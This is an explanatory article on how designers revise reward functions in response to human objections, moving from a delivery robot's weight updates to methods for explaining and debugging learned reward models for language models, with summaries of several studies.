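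The worst results came when the two sets overlapped only partly and the best option was not open to the person. Her choice could then be the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot would learn the opposite of what she wanted. In another example, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it inferred badly wrong weights from her choice.

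The robot can easily detect some mistakes in its assumptions about which options a person had in mind. If the shopkeeper says that it should have waited until the lunch crowd left, and waiting isn't among the options it assumes she had, her answer shows that its assumptions are wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe default behaviour. If she overlooked an option that the robot assumes she considered, it can't detect the mistake this way.

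The designer can reduce this risk by showing people options and asking them to choose. If she shows the shopkeeper a fast crossing, a slow crossing and the detour, she knows which options the shopkeeper is comparing. From the original complaint, the designer knows only that the shopkeeper preferred the detour to what she saw the robot do.

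## How does an objection become a change in the reward weights?

Suppose the designer has ruled out every other explanation for the shopkeeper's complaint. The robot's estimates are accurate, the shopkeeper knows how long the detour takes, and the three reward components cover what she cares about. The designer agrees that the robot should have gone round the plaza, so at least one weight must be wrong. The objection alone doesn't determine which weights to change or by how much. The designer can use an additive rule, which shifts the current weights directly, or a probabilistic rule, which tracks how likely different weights are.

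### Shifting the weights

The additive rule subtracts a multiple of the difference vector from the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta D$$

Here $D$ is the component values of the robot's choice minus those of the action the objector preferred, and $\eta$ is the step size. The update lowers the weights of components that were higher for the robot's choice and raises the weights of those that were higher for the alternative. The perceptron, a learning algorithm from the 1950s, corrects its errors in the same way.

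On the plaza, $D$ is $(6, -1.5, 1)$ for time, near-misses and energy, and the written weights are $(1, 3, 0.5)$. A step of 0.06 gives

$$(1,\,3,\,0.5) - 0.06\times(6,\,-1.5,\,1) = (0.64,\;3.09,\;0.44)$$

The action gap changes from 2 to $0.64\times 6 - 3.09\times 1.5 + 0.44 \approx -0.36$, so the robot now prefers the detour.

The near-miss weight has risen by 3% and the time weight has fallen by 36%, which is an odd response to a complaint about near-misses. Each step lowers the gap by $\eta$ times the sum of the squared differences, which is $36 + 2.25 + 1 = 39.25$, so time accounts for 92% of the reduction. The rule changes the time weight most because the time difference is numerically the largest.

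Those numbers depend on the units. If the designer had measured time in units ten times as long, the time difference would be 0.6 and the time weight 10, and the robot would behave as before. A step of 0.6 would then reverse the choice and give weights of $(9.64, 3.9, -0.1)$. The near-miss weight would rise by 30% and the time weight would fall by less than 4%. The energy weight would become negative, so the robot would earn reward for wasting energy. The designer could set any negative weight to zero, and in this case the robot would still go round.

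The original revision also has the side effect of making energy count for more relative to time, even though it lowered the energy weight. Only the ratios between weights matter, so $(0.64, 3.09, 0.44)$ is equivalent to about $(1, 4.83, 0.69)$. Nobody complained about the robot's energy use, but the change could affect its route on streets with no pedestrians.

*Normalisation* removes the dependence on units. The designer works out a typical size $s_i$ for the differences in each component and divides by its square:

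$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{D_i}{s_i^2}$$

If the top two routes typically differ by 5 units of time, 0.5 near-misses and 2 units of energy, a step of 0.2 gives weights of $(0.952, 4.2, 0.45)$. Most of the change now falls on near-misses, because a difference of 1.5 near-misses is unusually large, while a difference of 6 units of time is ordinary. She still has to choose which routes to use when calculating the typical differences, and routes from a week of quiet streets would give different values.

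She could also change one weight and leave the others alone:

| Revision | Time | Near-misses | Energy | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written weights | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Plain step of 0.06 | 0.64 | 3.09 | 0.44 | −0.36 |
| Normalised step of 0.2 | 0.95 | 4.2 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Near-miss weight only | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

All three revisions satisfy the shopkeeper. Changing a single weight makes most sense when the objector has given a reason, because going round the plaza also alters the time and energy used, even if she has no opinion about either. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) notes that people who correct a robot may not cleanly separate what they mean to convey about each feature, and cites earlier work by Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues on learning from physical corrections "one feature at a time". But if the shopkeeper's stated reason isn't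 what bothers her, this approach applies the whole correction to the wrong weight.

### Keeping several weights in play

The additive rule picks one set of weights and discards the rest. The probabilistic rule starts with a probability for each candidate set and raises the probability of those that make the objection likely:

$$P(w \mid \text{objection}) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\, w\cdot D}}\; P(w)$$

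$P(w)$ is the probability of the weights before the objection. The fraction is the probability that a person with those weights would prefer the detour. It is the noisy-choice model that Bobu and colleagues use, applied to two options. As before, $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses.

To keep the example small, suppose the time and energy weights are right, $\beta$ is 1, and the near-miss weight is 3, 4, 5 or 6. The designer thinks lower values are more likely. The last column also takes into account the shopkeeper's approval when the robot squeezed past the market stall, a move that saved 3 units of time and added one near-miss.

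| Near-miss weight | At first | Chance of the lunchtime objection | After the objection | After the approval too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 12% | 12% | 31% |
| 4 | 30% | 38% | 28% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 73% | 37% | 23% |
| 6 | 10% | 92% | 23% | 6% |

After the objection, 5 is the most likely weight, but 3 is still possible because the shopkeeper may have made a mistake. The designer can use the most likely weight, use the average, or ask about another situation where the remaining candidate weights rank the actions differently.

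After both judgments, the most likely weight is 4, which contradicts both of them. At that weight, the robot would still cut through the plaza at lunchtime and would also avoid the stall. The dominance check showed that no non-negative weights can satisfy both judgments, but this isn't visible in the rule's probabilities because they always add up to 100%. The designer can detect the conflict by calculating how likely the two judgments were in the first place. Averaged over her four candidates, the probability is 7.6%, compared with 25% for someone who answered by tossing a coin.

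Repeated complaints should be counted separately only if each is a fresh judgment. If the shopkeeper makes the same objection on ten days and the designer counts each one separately, the probability of a weight of 6 rises to 84%. But if all ten complaints come from one false belief or one bad experience, nine of them add very little evidence.

Both rules move the weights directly away from $D$. Under the noisy-choice model, this is the direction in which a small change makes the objection more likely the fastest, and the step is larger when the current weights make the objection less likely.

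### What the written weights are evidence of

The designer's starting probabilities still have a large effect after only one or two judgments. She could give the highest probability to the weights she wrote, but they may not deserve that much trust.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants instead of as the definition. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, and her test environment contains none. A reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote, so the robot shouldn't conclude from her reward function that she doesn't mind it driving through lava.

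They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she truly values in the environment she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights, $w^*$ the weights she really wants, and $\tilde\phi$ the component totals that the robot is expected to produce in the test environment when it follows $\tilde w$. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

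where $\beta$ now measures how good she is at designing rewards. Reversing this with Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

$Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential for every set of weights she could have written. This keeps the method from favouring weights merely because they give every behaviour a high score. $Z(w^*)$ is hard to calculate because each alternative reward function requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a sample of alternatives or have the robot infer the weights as if it had watched $\beta$ demonstrations with the totals $\tilde\phi$.

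A robot that uses these probabilities can plan cautiously wherever the plausible weights differ. On one of the paper's maps, a robot that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava, while the cautious robot goes around it.

Suppose near-miss weights of 3, 4, 5 and 6 would all have led to the same routes on the streets where our designer tested the robot. Her choice of 3 then doesn't show which of them she wants, and with no other reason to prefer one, she should give each a probability of 25%. The lunchtime objection would then raise the probability of 6 to 43%, compared with 23% in the table. If she had instead tested the robot on a busy plaza and been satisfied when it cut through, her choice of 3 would be evidence against the higher weights. It's therefore worth recording the situations in which she tested each weight.

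The designer faces a complication that Alice doesn't, because the written weights are evidence about what the designer wants, while the objection is evidence about what the shopkeeper wants. If she combines both in one calculation, she assumes that she and the shopkeeper share preferences. When they don't, the result is a compromise that neither chose, and its balance depends on $\beta$ and on how many times each was consulted.

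### Why the robot needs retraining

Once the designer has new weights, she has to retrain the robot, because the component values behind her calculation describe its old policy.

If the robot can also cross the plaza slowly, as in the earlier example, it will do so at a near-miss weight of 4.5, and the difference vector between crossing and going round becomes $(3, -0.7, 1)$. Applying the old objection to these values would mean raising the weight again, to above 5. But the shopkeeper objected to a fast crossing and may be happy with a slow one, so the designer should show her the new behaviour and ask again before raising the weight further.

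New weights can also undo behaviour that people liked. At a near-miss weight of 4.5, the robot will no longer squeeze past the market stall, a move the shopkeeper had approved. Before retraining, the designer should check the proposed weights against every judgment she has collected. This is easier if she stores the total time, near-misses and energy of each complete route that people compared, because those totals stay the same when the policy changes. Action values change with the policy because they include whatever the robot would do later.

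Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, provide a score for this kind of check. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* compares a person's ranking of trajectories, which are complete records of behaviour, with the ranking implied by a reward function and its discount factor. It is based on a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

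$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one of the paper's examples, a car gets 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car. These four options form six pairs. Someone who would rather leave the car parked than take the 10% risk of a crash disagrees with the reward function on that pair and agrees on the other five, which gives a coefficient of $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

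The shopkeeper has made three judgments that the designer can use: her lunchtime objection, her approval on the quieter plaza and her approval at the stall.

| Near-miss weight | Lunchtime | Quieter plaza | Market stall | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees | 0.33 |
| 3 | Disagrees | Agrees | Tie | 0 |
| 4.5 | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | 0.33 |

Raising the weight and lowering it improve the score by the same amount. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so the designer can't use it to decide whether the lunchtime crossing matters more than the stall.

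The score needs neither a correct reward function for comparison nor a trained agent. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't affect it in tasks without an end, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. But the score covers only the behaviour in the list, and the retrained robot may find a route that nobody has ranked.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions on behalf of an imaginary expert. The task was a small grid in which an agent tries to avoid being hungry but can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants could consult the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The researchers determined which reward function led to better agents by training agents with three algorithms and a range of settings. Participants picked the better function 65% of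 the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw the coefficient and a plot comparing the rankings.

These differences were statistically significant despite the small number of participants. But the ranking came from the task's own score, so the imaginary expert never made a mistake. Participants also chose between existing reward functions, which is easier than deciding how to revise one.

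### Weights that fit only the judged cases

Even if the new weights agree with every stored judgment, they may be wrong elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues warn of *reward overfitting*, in which adjusting a reward by trial and error can produce one that suits only one learning algorithm or one version of the environment. The self-driving researchers whom Knox and colleagues consulted had adjusted their rewards this way. In Serena Booth and colleagues' 2023 paper, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design: Misdesign through Overfitting and Invalid Task Specifications*, practitioners struggled to design good rewards for the same hunger-and-thirst task, according to Muslimani and colleagues.

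The danger grows with the number of components. The delivery robot's three weights give two ratios that affect its choices. A reward function with a dozen terms has eleven, and a designer who can adjust eleven numbers will often find a way to satisfy a handful of complaints. She can test the weights by holding back some judgments, fitting the weights to the rest and checking whether they predict the ones she held back. If she raised the near-miss weight to 4.5 because of the lunchtime objection, the stall would reveal the problem.

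Complaints are also a biased sample of the robot's choices. People on the plaza notice near-misses, while a customer whose parcel arrives late probably doesn't know that the robot took a detour. If the designer hears only from people on the plaza, each revision will raise the near-miss weight and none will lower it. She should also ask about randomly chosen trips, including ones that nobody complained about, and ask people waiting for parcels.

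More data from the same source may not help. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), trained agents to infer reward functions from ranked pairs of trajectories and tested them in new situations. Accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories with linear rewards and after 1,024 with neural-network rewards. Further examples from the same environments gave no information about the missing situations.

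### Correcting the explanation instead of the action

Mahmud and colleagues let people object to the agent's explanation of its reward. Their example is a self-driving car whose training data always show dogs with a pedestrian. Four reward functions fit the data. The car might ignore dogs, or it might learn to stop for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including leaves. If it learns to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, it may not stop for a dog on its own. Nobody can object to that behaviour until it happens, but an explanation of the reward could reveal the mistake beforehand.

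In their system, REVEALE, the agent uses the noisy-choice model to find the most likely reward function. A tester then asks it to explain the reward in a state taken from the data, and the agent reports that reward and a number for each feature's contribution. If the tester rejects this explanation, the agent produces another from a different plausible reward function, and the tester picks the better of the two. The agent rules out every reward function whose explanation would be closer to the one she rejected than to the one she picked. It then chooses the most likely of the rest and repeats the process until the tester accepts all its explanations. An earlier version of the algorithm, which Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein published in *REVEALE*, also keeps the best-scoring reward function found so far, so a poor revision doesn't automatically replace it.

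With a linear reward, one of Mahmud and colleagues' explanation methods outputs the weights themselves, because the reward's gradient with respect to the features is the weight vector. A tester who could supply the correct explanation would therefore be giving the agent the correct weights. Ranking two explanations is easier. Mahmud and colleagues show that each ranking of a random pair halves the remaining candidate weights on average, so seven rankings would eliminate 99% of them. They acknowledge that the pairs may not be random in practice. The calculation also assumes that every ranking is correct, and with linear rewards a single wrong ranking can permanently eliminate the right weights.

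They tested the system on five simulated tasks with 60 random seeds each. The agents received 64 rankings of explanations for linear rewards and 256 for neural-network rewards. The table gives the average reward in new situations:

| Task | Trajectories only | With ranked gradients | With ranked saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
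| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose safe roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought the agents close to the best possible result in four of the five tasks. Saliency maps helped in most tasks but made the dog task much worse. The maps show how strongly each feature affects the reward but not in which direction, so the agent learned that dogs mattered without learning whether stopping for them was good or bad. An agent can get worse even if a tester answers every question correctly.

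Mahmud and colleagues report no trials with human testers, and few people would willingly rank 256 pairs of explanations. The explanations also describe the reward in a single state instead of comparing two actions. Our designer could probably judge whether a weight looks wrong, but the shopkeeper might find it easier to compare two routes.

### Asking about what people overlooked

Merker and colleagues tested a related idea with people. They study robots that learn a reward function from demonstrations. In their main example, a person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee over a table, and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The arm passes a laptop at various distances, and the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just isn't paying attention to it.

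To represent this, they give every feature its own consistency parameter:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a demonstration, $\phi_i$ is its total for feature $i$, $\theta_i$ is the weight on that feature, and $\beta_i$ measures how carefully the person attended to the feature. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, changing $\theta_i$ has almost no effect on the probability of the demonstration, so the robot learns almost nothing about that weight.

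A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. It compares each feature's variation with that of simulated demonstrators who do or don't attend to that feature. The robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. It learns about that feature from the new demonstrations and about the rest from the old ones. In simulations with one neglected feature, this generally recovered the intended reward better than asking about features at random.

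In the study with people, 12 participants guided a real robot arm. The robot asked for demonstrations without giving them any guidance, first performed the movement it had learned, or named the feature it was unsure about. The normalised reward rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it first performed the movement. Naming the feature was statistically significantly better than either alternative.

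Much of this improvement seems to have come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. The researchers applied the special weighting only when the robot named a feature. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, naming the feature also led to a fall of 0.017. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has directed people's attention to a feature. This is reasonable, since participants often misidentified the neglected feature after watching the robot. But the robot always named the right feature in this study, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it names the wrong one.

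Naming the feature did not significantly reduce participants' workload. Five participants preferred naming the feature, five preferred to watch the robot's performance first, and two preferred no guidance.

The delivery robot's designer could apply the same principle to approvals. If the shopkeeper approves of a route while thinking only about near-misses, her approval is weak evidence about the energy weight. The designer could treat it that way, or ask the shopkeeper to consider energy specifically.

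### Can people tell whether an update helped?

After retraining, someone has to decide whether to keep the new policy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this decision with 280 people. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava, and suggested better moves. A program then chose the new policy from a small bank of trained ones by finding the one that matched the most suggestions. Each participant went through this process five times.

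One group received every update. Only 65% of these updates improved the policy's average performance over 18 test boards. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. Some saw them on the board where they had given their corrections, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The choice of board mattered most when an update made the agent worse overall. People made the right decision about these updates 42.0% of the time when they saw the original board, which is worse than guessing, and 72.7% of the time when they saw the high-contrast board. The original board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but an agent can improve there and get worse elsewhere. All participants had been told that updates could do harm.

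The groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and people thought the original board better showed how their feedback had changed the agent. If the designer shows the shopkeeper only the plaza at lunchtime, the shopkeeper may likewise approve a revision that causes trouble on other streets.

The high-contrast method is hard to use on a suspect reward function. Solomon and colleagues chose the board using the correct scoring rule, which they had also explained to the participants. Our designer is revising her weights because she doesn't know the correct ones. She could instead look for situations where the old and new policies differ most in time, near-misses or energy, taking each component separately. She wouldn't need the correct weights for this, but she would still overlook any component missing from the reward.

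### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

Each of these studies tests one part of the process. Mahmud and colleagues test the correction, Muslimani and colleagues test the choice between reward functions, and Solomon and colleagues test the decision to accept an update. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would cover the whole process from diagnosis to repair. A coding language model would receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, such as reward decomposition or comparisons with alternative actions. The model could use the method as often as its budget allowed, change the code and retrain the agent.

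The score measures how much of the lost performance the repair recovers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. $P_{\text{post}}$ is the repaired agent's performance, and the other two terms are the performance of the broken agent and of one without the fault. If the broken agent earns 2 points, the sound one 10 and the repaired one 8, the score is 0.75. The benchmark would subtract the score that the same language model achieves without any explanation method. If it managed 0.5 on its own, the method would get credit for only 0.25. Another version of the test would tell the model what the fault is, to show how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

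Several of the planned faults resemble those the delivery robot's designer must distinguish. On a grid with treasures worth 10 and 1, one fault sets a wrong weight by reducing the reward for the large treasure to 1.5. Another lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, so the agent collects small treasures nearby instead. Both faults could produce similar behaviour. Other tasks involve cooling a data centre and controlling traffic lights, with faults such as a temperature sensor that reads five degrees too high.

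Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a genuine symptom that isn't the cause. They also acknowledge that results for a language model may not apply to people, and that artificial faults may differ from real ones. EvalXRL had no results when they published the proposal in August 2026, and none seem to have appeared by early October. The proposal does cite a study by Olson and colleagues, but the flaw in that study was in the agent's input rather than its reward. The agent played Space Invaders and couldn't see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game states that would have changed the agent's action.

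A good repair score also doesn't necessarily show that the language model identified the cause of the problem. The benchmark doesn't require it to, and a change to the reward can sometimes compensate for a training fault, as on Jueng's grid. Such a repair would look as successful as one that fixed the training if judged by performance alone. Rachum and colleagues plan to note whether the model found the root cause, but not as a main measure, because they expect such judgments to be subjective.

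## What is the equivalent when the reward is itself a learned model?

The delivery robot's designer could change the near-miss weight because she had written it. Nobody can easily write down what makes a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models usually train a second neural network, a *reward model*, to predict which answers people will prefer. They train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the language model gives a bad answer, the reward model may not have a weight on accuracy that the developers can look up.

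A standard reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. It learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, $y^+$, and the worse one, $y^-$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the noisy-choice model again, with two options and a $\beta$ of 1. If one response scores 2 points more than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this prediction. Because a score has no clear meaning on its own, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) explains comparisons between responses.

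### Finding something to compare

The robot had a short list of routes, but a chatbot that writes 20-word replies from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words has $10^{60}$ possible replies, so nobody can score them all to find the second-best. The second-best reply would probably be of little use even if someone found it because, as with the steering angle, it might be almost the same as the best one, with one comma moved.

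Language models also usually report no action values, only a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. An investigator might therefore be tempted to use the second most probable response as the runner-up. But a less probable response is not the same as a lower-rewarded one. Developers often penalise the language model for moving too far from a *reference model*, typically the version that existed before this stage of training. The ideal policy under the usual form of this penalty is

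$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/k}$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Imagine that the delivery company has a chatbot and a customer asks when her parcel will arrive. The reference model gives one reply a probability of 20% and another a probability of 1%, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. With $k = 1$, the first reply is still about seven times as probable after training, although its reward is lower. A reply can also be improbable just because there are many other ways to word it.

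The investigator therefore has to score the alternatives with the reward model. They can compare the chosen response with a lower-scored response to the same prompt, but two independently written responses may differ in length, tone and facts, and the investigator can't tell from a single score for each which difference mattered. They can instead edit the chosen response and see how the score changes. A careful edit changes only one thing, so it comes closer to the comparison that Lipton recommends.

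Scoring complete responses avoids the one-step problem, and poor training of the language model can't distort the result. But the reward model is also trained, so its flaws may come from bad data or from failure to learn what the data showed.

### Two paths from the same state

Some learned rewards score an agent's steps through an environment instead of text. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explain such a reward by showing two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves gets +2. A viewer might guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane, but would need more pairs to tell which.

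To produce these pairs, a program takes a complete run by an agent trained on the learned reward. It builds alternative paths from each state along the run and keeps the pair with the highest quality score, which is a weighted sum of six criteria:

- The two paths should receive very different rewards (*validity*).
- They should otherwise be similar (*proximity*).
- The pair should differ from those already shown (*diversity*).
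- It should start where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others (*state importance*). The method has no action values, so it measures this by how unevenly the policy distributes its probability.
- The alternative should earn a high reward compared with the original (*realisticness*). This criterion brings the alternative closest to a runner-up.
- Both paths should be short (*sparsity*).

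Wehner and colleagues built the alternatives in two ways. The first was a tree search for the path with the best quality score. The second, Deviate and Continue, made the agent leave its original path for three steps and then let the policy take over, which should reduce the one-step problem.

They tested the explanations in a grid that represents a burning building. The true reward was 10 points for each person the agent rescued and 1 point for each step it spent using a fire extinguisher. They trained an expert agent on this reward and used 1,000 of its runs to infer a new reward function. They then generated 1,000 explanations of the inferred function with each method.

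A neural network stood in for the human audience. The researchers trained it on 800 pairs of paths to predict the average reward of each path and the difference between the two. Its inputs were 46 handmade features, such as the average distance to the nearest person in danger.

On unseen pairs, the correlation between the network's predictions and the learned reward was at most 0.60, so the predictions explained no more than about 36% of the variation. The network learned most from the tree search and least from randomly generated paths. A simpler linear model achieved correlations of only 0.1 to 0.4 and did best with Deviate and Continue, so it's unclear which method would suit people. The results were modest partly because the learned reward often gave different values to apparently similar situations.

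The network learned to predict what the reward function rewards, so its predictions don't show whether the function is right. Wehner and colleagues knew the true reward and could have tested whether the explanations revealed where the learned function departed from it, but they measured only agreement with the learned function. A person could notice a flaw by comparing the rewards for the two paths with her own judgment, for instance if the agent got more reward for walking past somebody in danger than for rescuing them. But when the paths differ in several ways, the method doesn't show whether the reward is wrong or reflects a trade-off she would accept.

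The best settings for the network may also be wrong for this purpose. Of the 30 sets of weights the researchers tried, the most informative one weighted large reward differences most and realisticness least. An investigator who doubts a trade-off would want more close decisions, where the rewards differ little.

### Editing a response until the preference reverses

Jiang and colleagues apply the contrastive approach to language. Their method begins with a prompt and two responses that the reward model has already ranked. GPT-4o picks out the words in each response that relate to 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. It then rewrites the higher-scored response 15 times, making it worse on one attribute each time, and rewrites the lower-scored one 15 times, making it better on one attribute each time. It mainly changes the words it picked out, so the rest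 of the response stays much the same.

The reward model scores all 30 rewrites. If a worsened version of the winner scores below the original loser, or an improved version of the loser scores above the original winner, the edit is a *counterfactual*. Otherwise it is a *semifactual*, which shows that the preference survives the change. In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the better response suggests revising bonding types and practising with a friend. Making the advice vaguer lowers its score but leaves it ahead. Changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" reverses the preference.

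Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small reward models and three sets of human preferences. The table shows how often it found at least one reversing edit for each of the two responses:

| Preference data | Edits by attribute | Random edits by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69% | 22% |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 (much longer responses) | 33% | 4% |

The random edits did badly mainly because they seldom improved the losing response enough to make it win.

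Repeating this over many comparisons gives each attribute's *preference flip rate*, the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the result. Only one of the three reward models had been trained on the harmlessness data. On those data, its preferences were the most sensitive to harmlessness and related attributes, while the other two showed a different pattern, which suggests that flip rates reflect real differences between the models. But flip rates can mislead, because a trivial edit can reverse the preference when two responses have nearly equal scores, and GPT-4o may make bigger changes for some attributes than for others.

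The edits can also show that two reward models prefer the same reply for different reasons. In one case, both models preferred a reply that declined to give private information about a phone number. Edits to five attributes reversed the first model's preference, including tone, relevance and sensitivity, which covers private information. Only edits to sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the first model did not recognise the privacy problem, but this seems too strong, since editing sensitivity did reverse its preference.

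A reversal does not in itself indicate a flaw. A reward model that rewards clarity should change its preference when an edit makes a clear answer confusing. The method found reversing edits about as often when the reward model agreed with people as when it disagreed (71% when it agreed and 67% when it disagreed on the harmlessness data, and 78% and 86% on the helpfulness data).

Some edits do expose a flaw, because they make a response worse in some respect and better in none. Many replies in the harmlessness data respond to a sensitive question with something like "What do you mean?", and the method often inserted "the hell" into them. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs. The three small reward models scored the ruder version higher in 75%, 56% and 51% of pairs, and two larger ones that performed well on a standard benchmark did so in 30% and 15%. This test works like the dominance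 check, since no sensible weights on politeness and helpfulness would favour the ruder reply.

Other edits leave the question open. Several of the reward models scored a reply about betting on dog fights higher after an edit added advice on spotting the winning dog. The edit made the reply both more informative and more harmful, so the higher score may reflect a trade-off between the two. Most developers would reject that trade-off, but they would be judging it by their own standards, because the method doesn't supply any.

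### Learning explanations from the effects of edits

A fixed list of 15 attributes can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to include. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to propose its own explanations. Each explanation, called a *mechanism*, briefly describes a behaviour that the higher-scored response shows and the lower-scored one lacks, such as answering the question before giving background.

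In the first stage, GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses that the reward model has scored, and a smaller language model, the *explainer*, learns to imitate them. Explanations learned this way may sound plausible without being true of the reward model, so the second stage tests them. The explainer proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs. For each one, another language model adds the behaviour that the explanation describes to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scores both edited responses. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score *and* removing it lowers the score.

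The last stage trains the explainer on these results with direct preference optimisation, which makes explanations that passed more likely, and those that failed less likely, than they were before this stage. The finished explainer needs no edits to explain a new pair.

He, Wu and colleagues tested it on 300 new pairs with three explanations each. These are the shares that passed in both directions for three reward models, with the smallest of the explainers they tried:

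| Source of explanations | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| RewardExplainer, first stage only | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| RewardExplainer, fully trained | 48% | 41% | 43% |

Feedback from the edits clearly helped, but more than half of the finished explainer's explanations still failed the test. The test is also lenient, because even a tiny movement in the right direction counts. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% of explanations would pass.

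The edits also sometimes change more than the feature being tested. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the hypothesis was that the better response scored higher because it answered directly before adding context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer in the better response to after the explanation lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75, but this edit also reworded the explanation, which may account for some of the drop.

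Even an explanation that passes may miss what is most wrong with a response. In another example, the prompt is to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, and the correct answer is $v = -1$. The reward model gave 4.81 to a response that worked through the steps and arrived at 24, and 2.39 to one that simply stated 4. The explainer attributed the difference partly to the step-by-step working, and the edits confirmed this. Neither the explanation nor the edits show that both answers are wrong. A developer could learn more by writing a short correct answer and checking whether the long wrong one outscores it.

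To look for flaws, He, Wu and colleagues use human preferences, which come from outside the reward model. They keep an explanation as a possible bias only if it passes the edit test and comes from a pair in which the reward model disagreed with a human preference. For RM-Mistral, six candidates remained after a language model merged and filtered them. These include padding an answer with repetition, using more formal wording, repeating the user's details back and adding precise-sounding estimates of uncertainty.

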